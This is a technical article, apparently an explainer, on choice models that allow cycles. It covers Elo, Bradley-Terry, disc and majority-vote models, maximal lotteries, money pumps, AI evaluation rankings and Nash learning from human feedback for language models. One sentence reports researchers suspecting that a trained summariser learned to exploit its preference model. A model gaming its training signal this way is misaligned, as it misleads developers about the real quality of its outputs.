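where a player's strength is u/v. Bertrand and colleagues call v consistency, because a player with a high v more reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. These numbers fit the three-player game that Elo ranks wrongly:

| Player | Strength | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.21 |

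Player 1 is the strongest but so inconsistent that they win only 55% of games against either opponent. Other strengths in the same order would fit equally well if the consistencies were adjusted to match, so only the order of the strengths has a definite meaning. The formula resembles the moderate utility model, which divides a difference in value by a distance. Here 1/(v(A) × v(B)) takes the place of the distance, but it doesn't have to satisfy the triangle inequality.

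One disc can fit any table of three players in which no probability is zero or one. Larger tables may need several discs added together, and at most one of them can be transitive. Vadori and Savani show that the transitive disc can put players in the wrong order even when the full table has a clear ranking. In rare cases, a table with a clear ranking splits into two cyclic discs and no transitive one. The ratings in multidimensional Elo can also put players in the wrong order. Finding out whether choices form a cycle therefore requires checking who usually wins in the full table.

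Bertrand and colleagues hid a fifth of the entries in many game tables and predicted them from the rest. On average across the games, their method predicted the hidden entries more accurately than multidimensional Elo and used fewer numbers per player. In an artificial game made of a single cyclic disc, Elo's typical error was about 28 percentage points, while the disc method was almost exact.

They also fitted one disc to games between people. For strong chess players on the website Lichess, the disc was fully transitive when they used only pairs with more than 80 games. For the strategy game StarCraft II, the disc was less clearly transitive, even for pairs with more than 200 games. They conclude that both games are mainly transitive, chess more so than StarCraft.

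### Why vectors are hard to fit

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model is easy because the log-likelihood, the total log-probability of the observed choices, has a single peak. This is guaranteed because the log-probability of each choice is concave, meaning that its value at the average of several parameter settings is at least the average of its values at those settings. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that models which give each option a vector lose this guarantee if they allow cycles.

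Concavity rules out cycles. In a cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability above one half. The three winners and the three losers are the same options, so their vectors have the same average. If the model were concave, an option with this average vector would have to beat an identical option more than half the time, which is impossible.

The computer may therefore stop at a peak that isn't the highest. In Makhijani and Ugander's experiments, five runs from different starting points reached nearly equal peaks, so the problem may be mild for small data sets.

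Another difficulty is that the blade-chest model needs many dimensions. Makhijani and Ugander report that it improves only modestly on Bradley-Terry when it has a few. It performs well when it has about as many dimensions as there are players, but it then has about as many parameters as the full table has entries.

They propose a majority vote model instead. Each option has three scores, and every comparison consists of three noisy contests, one for each score. The option that wins at least two contests wins the comparison. These scores produce a cycle:

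| Option | First score | Second score | Third score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | −1 | 1 |

A is ahead of B on the first two scores, B is ahead of C on the last two, and C is ahead of A on the first and third. Multiplying all the scores by a large number brings each win rate in the cycle close to 100%. Makhijani and Ugander prove that three scores per option are enough to represent a cycle of any length and strength, and any probabilities among three options.

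An option with a single random score can't produce such strong cycles. Suppose each of four dice has these faces:

- A: 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0
- B: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3
- C: 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2
- D: 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1

Four options with independent random scores can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each two thirds of the time. The lowest win rate in a cycle of four can't be higher than this. With three options, the limit is about 62%, and with any number of options, at least one win rate in the cycle must be 75% or lower.

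### Fitting the whole table at once

Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, avoid the problem of multiple peaks by treating the entries in the table of log-odds as the unknowns. The log-likelihood is concave in those entries, even when the table contains cycles. Makhijani and Ugander's theorem doesn't apply because it concerns models whose unknowns are the options' vectors.

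A table with no restrictions would just reproduce the observed frequencies. Lee and Chen therefore limit its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its pattern strengths (singular values). In a skew-symmetric matrix, nonzero patterns come in pairs of equal strength, and each pair corresponds to one disc. The rock-paper-scissors table above has two patterns of strength 3, so its nuclear norm is 6. Lee and Chen cap the norm at C × n for n options, so C must be at least 2 to allow this table.

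Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with log-odds of zero for every pair.
2. Change the entries in the direction that makes the observed results more probable.
3. If the nuclear norm is now too large, subtract a threshold from the singular values, as in singular value thresholding, using the smallest threshold that brings the total within the limit.
4. Repeat until the table stops changing.

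The average of two tables that satisfy the limit also satisfies it, so the search can't get stuck at a lower peak. Lee and Chen choose C by trying 20 values and picking the one that best predicts results they left out of the fit.

If the true table satisfies the limit and people compare a fraction p of the pairs, then with high probability

average squared error ≤ constant × C / √(pn)

They also prove that no method can improve on this rate for all such tables. If C stays fixed, cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as many options. Under SST, singular value thresholding has the same rate, but the best possible method does much better. The result assumes that all pairs have roughly similar chances of being compared, and that the average option is compared with at least about log n others.

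Shah and colleagues showed that, with one choice per pair, assuming moderate stochastic transitivity (MST) isn't enough to make the error shrink as the number of options grows. Under Lee and Chen's assumptions, the error does shrink, even though they don't assume a ranking. This is because a ranking alone can leave many probabilities unrelated, while a limit on the patterns connects them even if the choices form cycles. If the probabilities are unrelated, C has to grow in proportion to √n and the guarantee no longer holds.

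### StarCraft and tennis

Lee and Chen tested their method on professional StarCraft II matches from 2010 to 2016 and men's professional tennis matches from 2000 to 2018. They held back 30% of the matches for testing.

| | StarCraft II | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Players in training data | 1,958 | 723 |
| Pairs who had met | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Chosen value of C | 2.98 | 0.43 |
| Winners predicted correctly, Lee and Chen | 76.6% | 65.2% |
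| Winners predicted correctly, Bradley-Terry | 71.3% | 65.8% |

The gain for StarCraft is substantial, and the loss for tennis is small. Lee and Chen suggest that StarCraft players can choose among many units and strategies, each better against some opponents than others. Professional tennis players have fewer such choices, and opponents quickly exploit any weakness. Lee and Chen also point out that the Bradley-Terry model has fewer numbers to estimate, which helps when the model is nearly right.

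The limit may also have hurt the tennis predictions by compressing differences in skill. The nuclear norm of a table made only of score differences is 2n times the standard deviation of the scores. With C at 0.43, that standard deviation can't exceed about 0.21, so a player would beat someone one standard deviation weaker only 55% of the time. Limiting only the remainder and leaving the scores free might avoid this.

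The StarCraft result is also limited because Lee and Chen divided the matches at random, so the training data can include other matches between the same two players as a test match. A method that can adjust individual pairs benefits more from this than a score model does. Its advantage might be smaller for players who have never met, or for matches played after all those in the training data.

Lee and Chen also report that 70% of StarCraft triplets violate "stochastic transitivity". They count violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which don't require a cycle, so this doesn't mean that 70% contain cycles. For example, if A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 59% of the time, the triplet counts as a violation, even though the ranking is clearly A, B, C.

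The 70% also describes the fitted table, not observed results. It covers all 1.2 billion possible triplets, in most of which the players had never met, and includes violations of any size. A table of random probabilities would violate SST in 75% of triplets, so the 70% shows that the fitted table is far from a score model, but not how many cycles StarCraft has. It is therefore compatible with Bertrand and colleagues' conclusion, based on results from the same website, that StarCraft is mainly transitive.

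### Adjusting individual pairs

A short vector assumes that an option's departures from its score follow a pattern across opponents. Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, instead give each pair its own adjustment:

log-odds of A over B = score(A) − score(B) + adjustment(A, B)

If every pair had its own adjustment, the model would again be a full table. Spearing and colleagues therefore sort the pairs into a few groups and give all pairs in a group the same adjustment, which is zero for one of the groups. They also allow teams to share a score. Their algorithm moves between versions of the model with different numbers of groups and spends more time on versions that explain the results well. The predictions average over these versions.

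The model was applied to nine seasons of American League baseball, with 14 or 15 teams per season. In the most probable version for 2018, every nonzero adjustment was the same size. Each pair of teams either followed the scores or departed from them by that amount in one direction or the other.

They fitted each model to a random 70% of a season's games and predicted the rest, repeating this 100 times. They measured the average log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual result. A coin toss has a log loss of 0.693, and the table shows how much each model reduced this, averaged over the nine seasons.

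| Model | Reduction in log loss per game |
|---|---|
| Spearing and colleagues | 0.047 |
| Majority vote | 0.022 |
| Blade-chest | 0.021 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.017 |

Their model came first in every season, and its improvement over a coin toss is 2.8 times that of Bradley-Terry. But baseball is hard to predict, and even the best model reduces the log loss by only 7%. The two models with short vectors barely improve on ordinary scores, which suggests that baseball's departures from such scores don't follow the patterns these models assume.

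Explanations for particular pairs are less certain. Spearing and colleagues highlight Baltimore, which won 11 of its 19 games against the higher-ranked Tampa Bay in 2018. If Baltimore had a 30% chance of winning each game, it would win at least 11 of the 19 about 1% of the time. But there are 105 pairs of teams, so a result this unusual could appear in one of them by chance.

The method also has drawbacks that vector models avoid. Games between other teams provide little information about a particular pair's adjustment, so the model can't learn it for teams that have never met. Lee and Chen consider the algorithm too slow for large numbers of players.

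### Letting the pair decide which features matter

*Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) starts from features of the options that the analyst already knows. The model assumes that everyone gives a feature the same weight, and that people compare two options using only the features on which those options differ most. The log-odds of choosing one option over the other are the weighted sum of the differences on those features. If people used every feature, this would be an ordinary score model.

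Suppose people rate three phones on three equally important features and decide each choice by the feature with the largest difference.

| Phone | Camera | Battery | Screen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 8 | 23 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 9 | 22 |
| C | 7 | 9 | 5 | 21 |

People usually choose phone A over B for its camera, B over C for its screen, and C over A for its battery. These choices form a cycle even though the total scores across all features rank the phones A, B, C. Bower and Balzano treat the ranking by all features as the one worth recovering, and the cycle as a distortion caused by seeing only two options at a time.

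This model is easy to fit because only the weights are unknown. For each pair, the analyst can set the unused features to zero and then run an ordinary logistic regression, which has no false peaks. The model can also predict choices between new options, unlike a model that learns each option's vector from its past results. But the analyst needs to know the relevant features and have a good rule for which ones people use. For options such as pieces of text, a neural network can calculate vectors without a list of features.

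Bower and Balzano tested the model on people's judgments about which of two US legislative districts had a more compact shape. They trained it on 5,150 judgments about 94 pairs. Of the 48 triplets in which people had compared all three pairs, 17 violated SST, 3 violated MST and none violated weak stochastic transitivity (WST). In one triplet, people always chose A over B and chose B over C 67% of the time, but chose A over C only 70% of the time, when SST requires 100%. With around 55 judgments per pair, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Bower and Balzano suggest that A's irregular outline stands out next to either B or C, while B and C look alike, so people comparing them have to consider all their features.

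They then used the fitted weights to predict how people rank several districts at once. Their measure of agreement is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Averaged over seven sets of rankings, it was 0.35 for their model and 0.21 for a Bradley-Terry model with the same features. But a neural network that gives each district a single score reached 0.28. Some of the gain over Bradley-Terry may therefore come from the simple way Bradley-Terry combined the features, not from its use of one score per district.

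In a second data set, people looked at photographs of two shoes and chose the one that was more open, pointy, sporty or comfortable. Bower and Balzano's model was no more accurate than the Bradley-Terry model. Both predicted the majority choice for about 77% of easy pairs and 59% of hard ones.

### Are the gains smaller for human preferences?

The largest improvements come from games, where cycles can arise because players adopt strategies that work against particular opponents. A snack or a song stays the same whatever people compare it with, although people may still focus on different features in different pairs.

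Judgments about districts and shoes are also not quite preferences, because people were asked about a property of each object instead of which one they wanted. Makhijani and Ugander used ballots from seven elections and ratings of 100 jokes, which are closer to preferences. They converted both into pairwise choices and compared them with results for characters in the video game Super Street Fighter IV.

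| Data | Triplets | Triplets with cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Seven elections | 1,757 | 29 (1.7%) |
| Jokes | 161,700 | 90 (0.06%) |
| Street Fighter characters | 6,545 | 476 (7.3%) |

All three rates are far below the 25% expected from random probabilities, and 18 of the 29 election cycles come from a single election. Each ballot or list of ratings gives a ranking, which can't contain a cycle, so these cycles come from pooling people who disagree. They can't show whether any individual has cyclic preferences.

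For the jokes, the majority vote model had a typical error of 2.1 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for both the blade-chest model and another model with three numbers per joke. With so few cycles in the data, most of this advantage must come from fitting the other probabilities better. The models performed about equally well on the elections. Makhijani and Ugander compared only models that allow cycles in these tests, so the results don't show whether any of them would predict votes or joke preferences better than ordinary Bradley-Terry scores.

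## How is a best option chosen without scores?

In a score model, the best option is the one with the highest score. A table of choice probabilities may not identify a best option, especially if the majority choices form a cycle. Even when the table gives a clear ranking, two different options can each count as best. In the earlier three-player game, player 1 beats each opponent slightly more than half the time, but player 2 wins more games overall. Choosing the best option from a table therefore requires a rule, and there are several in voting theory.

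### Four rules

- A Condorcet winner is an option that people choose more than half the time against every other option.
- The Copeland rule gives an option one point for each opponent it beats and half a point for each tie, and picks the option with the most points.
- The Borda rule picks the option with the highest Borda score, which is its average probability of being chosen against the others.
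- A maximal lottery is a random choice among the options, with probabilities set so that no option beats it on average.

Germain Kreweras described maximal lotteries in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn proposed them independently in 1984.

| Rule | Does an answer always exist? | Is it unique? |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | No, a cycle can rule it out | Yes |
| Copeland | Yes | Often not, because ties are common |
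| Borda | Yes | Yes, unless the top averages are exactly equal |
| Maximal lottery | Yes | Almost always |

A theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928 implies that a maximal lottery always exists. The theorem applies to a game in which two players each name an option without knowing the other's choice, and someone then chooses between the two options. It implies that each player can randomise in a way that guarantees some average result, whatever the opponent does. The game is the same for both players, so this result must be an even split. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, note that the lottery is unique whenever an odd number of voters each rank all the options without ties. A computer can find a maximal lottery quickly by linear programming.

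If there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other by majority, the lottery picks it with certainty. It therefore randomises only when no such option exists, which may be uncommon with few options. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with 15 voters whose preferences depend on positions in a political space, where a Condorcet winner existed in 98% of cases with three options and 59% with 50 options.

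### One cycle under all four rules

Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and C over A 70% of the time. There is no Condorcet winner, and the Copeland rule gives a three-way tie because each option beats one other. The Borda rule picks B:

| Option | Sum of choice probabilities | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | 0.60 |
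| C | 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 | 0.45 |

To find the maximal lottery, we first convert the probabilities into margins, the share of choices an option wins minus the share it loses. A beats B by 0.2, B beats C by 0.6 and C beats A by 0.4. Let a, b and c be the lottery's probabilities of picking A, B and C. In a cycle of three, the lottery must tie with every option on average:

- Against A, B loses by 0.2 and C wins by 0.4, so 0.4c = 0.2b and b = 2c.
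- Against B, A wins by 0.2 and C loses by 0.6, so 0.2a = 0.6c and a = 3c.

The probabilities add up to one, so the lottery picks A half the time, B a third of the time and C a sixth of the time. The lottery also ties with C, because 0.6 × 1/3 equals 0.4 × 1/2. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

The rules disagree because they are based on different opponents. B has the highest Borda score because it beats C by a wide margin, so it does best against an opponent picked at random, with equal chance, from the other two options. But anyone who always picks B loses 60% of the time to an opponent who always picks A. The lottery guards against the worst opponent. It rarely picks C, which loses heavily to B, and picks A most often because A beats B.

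Kreweras's version uses only the direction of each majority, not its size. It would give each option in this cycle a probability of one third, as the usual version does for Condorcet's three voters.

Many people would object to settling an important election by lot. Brandl and colleagues consider lotteries better suited to frequent decisions, such as which song a radio station plays next. The probabilities can also be used as shares to divide something, such as a budget. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) gives an example in which 100 delegates consider four proposals for dividing a national budget. Seventy prefer A to B, 55 prefer B to C and 55 prefer C to A, while D loses heavily to A and C. The maximal lottery gives A and B a weight of one sixth each and C a weight of two thirds. Averaging the proposals with these weights gives education 25% of the budget,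 transport 27%, health 30% and the military 18%. The method assumes that money for a department doesn't become less valuable as the department receives more.

### A utility for each pair

A maximal lottery can also describe how one person with cyclic preferences might choose. *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (Fishburn, 1988) gives an example from a 1954 study by Kenneth May, who asked 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners. The table shows how the partners compare on each attribute.

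| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Best | Worst | Middle |
| Y | Middle | Best | Worst |
| Z | Worst | Middle | Best |

X is better than Y on two of the three attributes, Y is better than Z on two, and Z is better than X on two. Seventeen students chose in a cycle, all in this direction. If they had chosen at random, about eight would have followed each of the two possible cycles.

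Expected utility theory can't represent such preferences, because it gives each outcome a score and ranks gambles by their average score. Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear utility instead gives a number φ(x, y) to each pair of outcomes. The number is positive if the person prefers x to y, and φ(y, x) is always −φ(x, y). To compare two gambles p and q, the person averages these numbers over all the pairs of outcomes that the gambles could produce:

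φ(p, q) = the sum of p(x) × q(y) × φ(x, y) over all outcomes x and y

Here p(x) is the chance that gamble p gives outcome x, and q(y) is the chance that q gives y. The person prefers p to q if the total is positive. If φ(x, y) always equals u(x) − u(y), the theory reduces to expected utility.

If someone's strengths of preference equalled the margins in the worked cycle, they would have no best option among A, B and C, but they would have a best gamble, with the same probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. They would not strictly prefer any option or other gamble to it.

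Cycles can arise in this theory even if the person ranks all the outcomes consistently. Brandl and Brandt study the case where φ is 1, 0 or −1, so a person prefers whichever gamble is more likely to give the better outcome. Someone who used this rule on the four dice described earlier would prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, despite always preferring a higher number.

### The money pump

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is that they let other people take your money. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy, 2014) traces it to a paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. Suppose you own A, and you prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. You pay a little to swap A for C, then pay again to swap C for B, and again to swap B for A, which leaves you with A and less money than you started with.

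Fishburn replied that the pump involves strategy and deception, which go beyond the basic problem of choice, and that a sensible person who understood the scheme would not take part. He also argued that a person with cyclic preferences can choose a mixture of A, B and C that they like at least as much as anything else available, so they would have no reason to pay for a swap. He acknowledged that his rejection of transitivity as a requirement of rationality was a minority view.

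Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, agrees that foresight defeats the standard pump. If you know that you will eventually pay to return to A, you can stop after the first swap and keep C. But he constructs another pump that works on someone who knows the whole scheme in advance. You own A and receive up to three offers, which end as soon as you accept one:

1. Pay a small fee and keep A.
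2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

You reason backwards from the last offer. You would accept the third offer because you prefer C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and you would take B. The first offer is then a choice between ending up with B and ending up with A minus the fee. If the fee is small enough, you pay it, although you could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

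This answers Fishburn's first reply, because nobody deceives you. His second reply is also incomplete, because the person making the offers doesn't have to include a mixture, and if you choose one and draw A, you will again prefer C to what you have. The argument assumes, however, that you decide at each step by comparing only the outcomes still available. If you could resolve at the start to refuse every offer, and stick to that, you would lose nothing. Gustafsson argues that such resolve is not a satisfactory defence, but cyclic preferences are clearly less costly for someone who has it.

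The argument is weaker against using a maximal lottery for a group, because majority preferences can form a cycle even when every member has a consistent ranking. But a committee that decided each swap by majority vote could still fall for the same scheme.

### Adding near-copies

Borda and Bradley-Terry rankings can change when someone adds more versions of an existing option. Suppose we add two copies of A to the worked cycle. Each copy has the same results as A against B and C, and wins half of its comparisons with A and with the other copy.

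| Option | Borda score before | Borda score after | Lottery before | Lottery after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.475 for each version | 1/2 | 1/2 in total for all versions |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.575 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

C moves from joint last to first, although the choices between A, B and C have not changed. Each copy adds an opponent that C usually beats and B usually loses to. When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry scores give the same order as Borda.

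The lottery changes only how the versions of A share their half of the probability. If one version beats the others even 51% of the time, it gets the whole half. If the copies' results against B and C differ slightly from A's, the probabilities for B and C change only slightly.

Copies of an option can also distort a score model's predictions when there is a clear ranking. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. The best-fitting Elo ratings give A about a 78% chance of beating C. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to about 63%, because most of the games now involve B and those games are close.

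Some non-random rules also withstand copies, but it seems reasonable to want more: if two groups of voters would each accept the same outcome, the combined group should accept it too. The Borda rule meets this condition but is vulnerable to copies. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) prove that no non-random rule can both meet the condition and withstand copies if adding one voter must always be able to break a tie. Maximal lotteries do both. They are the only rule that does so under a stronger condition on how copies share their probability, given a few technical assumptions and an unlimited supply of possible options.

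### Ranking AI agents

Lanctot and colleagues apply voting rules to AI agents by treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents by performance, so scores from different tasks don't need a common scale. In their example of a five-event contest, C beats A in three events and B in three, while A beats B in four. C is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others in most events, but Elo and the Borda rule both tie A and C.

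In rankings of real AI systems, the choice of voting rule made little difference to which system came first. All nine voting rules and Elo ranked Rainbow first among eight agents playing 54 Atari games. Another agent, A3C, ranged from second to fifth depending on the rule, because it won many games outright but did less well on others. Among 25 language models tested on eight tasks in 2023, GPT-4 came first under every rule.

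Maximal lotteries can produce a full ranking if the winners are removed and the calculation is repeated with the remaining agents. With the language models, each of the first six rounds had a single winner, which beat every other remaining model on more tasks than it lost. The seventh round produced a lottery between two models.

They also used about 28,000 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game, to predict the order in which players would finish in 3,000 other games. The Copeland rule made the best predictions, clearly outperforming Elo, while Borda did worse than Elo. A maximal lottery for the nearly 53,000 players would have required a table with about 2.8 billion entries.

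Maximal lotteries can be very sensitive to who votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes English and Spanish speakers comparing three language models. In both groups, model 1 beats model 2 and model 2 beats model 3, each 80% of the time. English speakers also choose model 1 over model 3 80% of the time, but Spanish speakers choose model 3 over model 1 80% of the time. If 51% of the votes come from English speakers, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and the lottery always picks it. If 49% do, the majorities form a cycle, and the lottery picks models 1 and 3 about 49.5% of the time each. Model 3's probability jumps from zero to almost half, although it has the lowest Borda score in both cases.

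Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which maximises the win rate under the least favourable mix of users. On votes from Arena, the ordinary maximal lottery always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery spread its probability over four models, which improved results for the language groups that Gemini 2.5 Pro served worst and slightly worsened them for the other groups.

*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a separate lottery for each context, such as a prompt. Each context usually has data on only a few pairs, so the method, NashEval, first estimates the missing margins and corrects for errors in those estimates. It then trains a model to output a lottery directly from a context.

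They tested it on ten language models with 8,742 prompts and on five driving agents with 256 sets of goals. Preferences came from three judges, each with consistent rankings, so any cycles were due to disagreement between judges. The table shows the average margin by which the best possible opponent would beat each method's choice. A perfect lottery for every context would score zero.

| Method | Language models | Driving agents |
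|---|---|---|
| NashEval | 0.380 | 0.066 |
| Borda ranking for each context | 0.395 | 0.099 |
| Bradley-Terry scores for each context | 0.401 | 0.232 |
| One maximal lottery for all contexts | 0.423 | 0.105 |

For the language models, accounting for the prompt helped more than giving up scores. A Borda ranking for each prompt achieves about two thirds of NashEval's improvement over a single lottery. For the driving agents, it achieves only about a sixth, so the lottery matters more. NashEval's score of 0.380 is far from zero. Ma and colleagues write that NashEval beats every competitor head to head, but in their results ordinary Bradley-Terry scores beat it by 0.014 on the language models.

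## What happens when language models are trained without a reward score?

Developers use human choices to train language models as well as to rank them. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A neural network called the reward model takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a single number, the reward. Developers fit this network by maximum likelihood, with the rewards as the latent scores in a Bradley-Terry model. The network calculates each reward from the text, so it can score answers nobody has compared. The language model then generates many answers, and further training makes those with high rewards more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model limits how much errors in the rewards can distort the training.

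Training without a separate reward model can still involve a score for each answer. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method from 2023, trains the language model directly on human choices but still uses the Bradley-Terry formula. An answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the starting model was. Raheja and Pochhi list Bradley-Terry as the preference model behind this method and two common forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO, so none of the three can represent a cycle.

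### A game between two models

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Munos, Valko and colleagues replaced the reward model with a pairwise preference model, a method they first described in 2023. A preference model takes a prompt and two answers and returns the probability that people choose one over the other. To build one, they gave a language model a text and two summaries, instructed it to output 1 or 2 for the better summary, and trained it on 92,820 human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The model doesn't score each summary separately, so it can represent any table of choice probabilities.

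Without rewards, training needs another goal. A language model gives each possible answer some probability, and researchers call these probabilities its policy. The preference between two policies is an average:

P(policy 1 over policy 2) = the average of P(y over z), with y drawn from policy 1 and z from policy 2

Munos and colleagues look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. This is a game between two policies, and at its equilibrium neither can improve by changing. The equilibrium policy is a maximal lottery over answers.

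In one example, 32% of people always choose answer B over A, 34% always choose A over C, and 34% always choose C over B. Each group chooses at random in the other two comparisons. The majority preferences form a cycle, and A has a very slightly higher reward than the others. A model trained on the reward alone would always give A, while the equilibrium gives A and B 34% of the time each and C 32%. If the first group grew to just over a third of the population, a model trained on the reward would always give B instead, but the equilibrium would hardly change.

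### Reaching the equilibrium

Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a prompt.
2. Draw one answer from the model in training and one from an opponent.
3. Use the preference model to calculate the probability that people choose the first answer, and subtract one half.
4. Subtract a penalty if the model in training is more likely than the starting model to give that answer.
5. Make the answer more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

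If the opponent is a copy of the current model, training can cycle, as when a rock-paper-scissors player switches to paper because rock has become common, and then to scissors. If the opponent is always the starting model, training may find answers that beat that model and little else. Munos and colleagues use a blend of the two models as the opponent, raising each model's probabilities to a power and multiplying them. For a simplified model that stores a separate probability for every answer, they prove that this method approaches the equilibrium of the game with the penalty. After T steps, the remaining distance is at most a constant divided by T.

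They also trained models to write summaries and used PaLM 2 Large, a much larger language model, to judge the summaries. The table shows how often each version beat a model trained on rewards. Each figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

| Opponent during training | Wins against the reward-trained model |
|---|---|
| Copy of the current model | 49% |
| Blend with a 12.5% weight on the starting model | 60% |
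| Blend with a 50% weight on the starting model | 50% |
| Blend with a 75% weight on the starting model | 28% |
| Starting model only | 15% |

The 60% is the best result from six blends, so it probably overstates the advantage of training without a reward score. All versions beat the starting model at least 94% of the time, even the one that lost badly to the reward-trained model. Munos and colleagues suspect that this version learned to exploit the preference model. They say they did not design the experiment to show that either approach is superior.

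The penalty also changes the equilibrium, so a model trained this way doesn't fully solve the original game. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that optimistic multiplicative weights can reach the original equilibrium without a penalty. This method updates the policy twice in each round, using the previous round's result as a forecast of the next. After an initial period, the error shrinks by a constant factor with each step. With an earlier method, EGPO, cutting the error tenfold could take about ten times as many steps.

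The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every possible answer some probability. Rock-paper-scissors has one, but most prompts probably don't. No equilibrium includes an answer that loses to all the others, and if one answer beats all the others, the equilibrium contains only that answer. The theorem's upper limit on the length of the initial period also grows roughly as the sixth power of one divided by the smallest probability in the equilibrium. With a thousand equally likely answers, that factor alone is a billion billion. Training could be much faster than this limit, but the theorem doesn't show that it will be practical for language models.

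### When the highest reward loses the vote

Maximising a reward can go against the majority even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Munos and colleagues show this with three answers.

| Answer | Strength | Reward (logarithm of strength) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 2.20 |
| C | 2 | 0.69 |

People choose B over A 90% of the time, B over C 82% of the time and C over A 67% of the time. If the model can give any answer, it should always give B, which has the highest reward and beats both of the others.

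Now suppose the model must give A exactly twice as often as B, but can give C any fraction of the time. A mixture of two thirds A and one third B has an average reward of 0.73, while always giving C has a reward of 0.69, so reward training selects the mixture. But C beats the mixture with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/11 = 50/99, or 50.5%. B's high reward raises the mixture's average, but B can add at most one third to the mixture's win rate, because the mixture gives B only a third of the time.

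The majority is tiny here, but it can be larger. If the strengths of A, B and C are 1, 1,000 and 9, reward training still selects the mixture, although C beats it 60% of the time. Real training has no such exact restriction, but its penalty for moving away from the starting model can have a similar effect. If the starting model gives A twice as often as B, a strong penalty keeps the ratio close to two to one.

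Rewards also depend on which answers people compared, unless the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Elo ratings have the same problem when some players meet more often than others. A language model's answers change as it improves during training, so developers who collect new comparisons may have to fit the rewards again. In principle, a pairwise preference model avoids this because the probability for one pair doesn't depend on which other pairs people compared. With limited data, it will still be less accurate for kinds of answers that were rare in training.

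### Is the right order enough?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, defend scores by arguing that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. Its predicted choice probabilities can be wrong, because any increasing transformation of the rewards leaves the best answer on top. They therefore suggest a simpler method, in which a classifier takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The log-odds of winning serve as the reward.

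This defence works well if a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. It is weaker when training averages the rewards or balances them against something else, such as a penalty, because their sizes then matter as well as their order. In the three-answer example, raising C's reward from 0.69 to 1 doesn't change the order of the answers, but it lifts C above the mixture's 0.73, so reward training would choose C.

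The defence also assumes that every answer has a true value and that people's choices are noisy judgments of it. If the majority choices form a cycle, there is no right order for a reward model to learn.

Sun and colleagues also explain how reward models can work with so little data. In a public ranking of 130 chatbots, people made more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot took part in over 26,000 on average. In reward training, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, far too few to estimate a separate score for it. The network has to infer the score from features that the answer shares with others. Sun and colleagues prove that the estimated differences in reward approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the true reward varies smoothly with those features. A pairwise preference model also has to learn from sparse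 data, but it can't rely on each answer having a single score.

### Vectors instead of scores

Comparing 100 answers with one another takes 4,950 runs of a pairwise preference model, one for each pair, but only 100 runs of a reward model. The order of the two answers in a pair can also affect the result, because a language model processes one after the other. Developers can shuffle the order during training, but *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the outputs remain highly asymmetric. Running the model in both orders and averaging the results would make the two probabilities for each pair sum to one, but it would double the number of runs.

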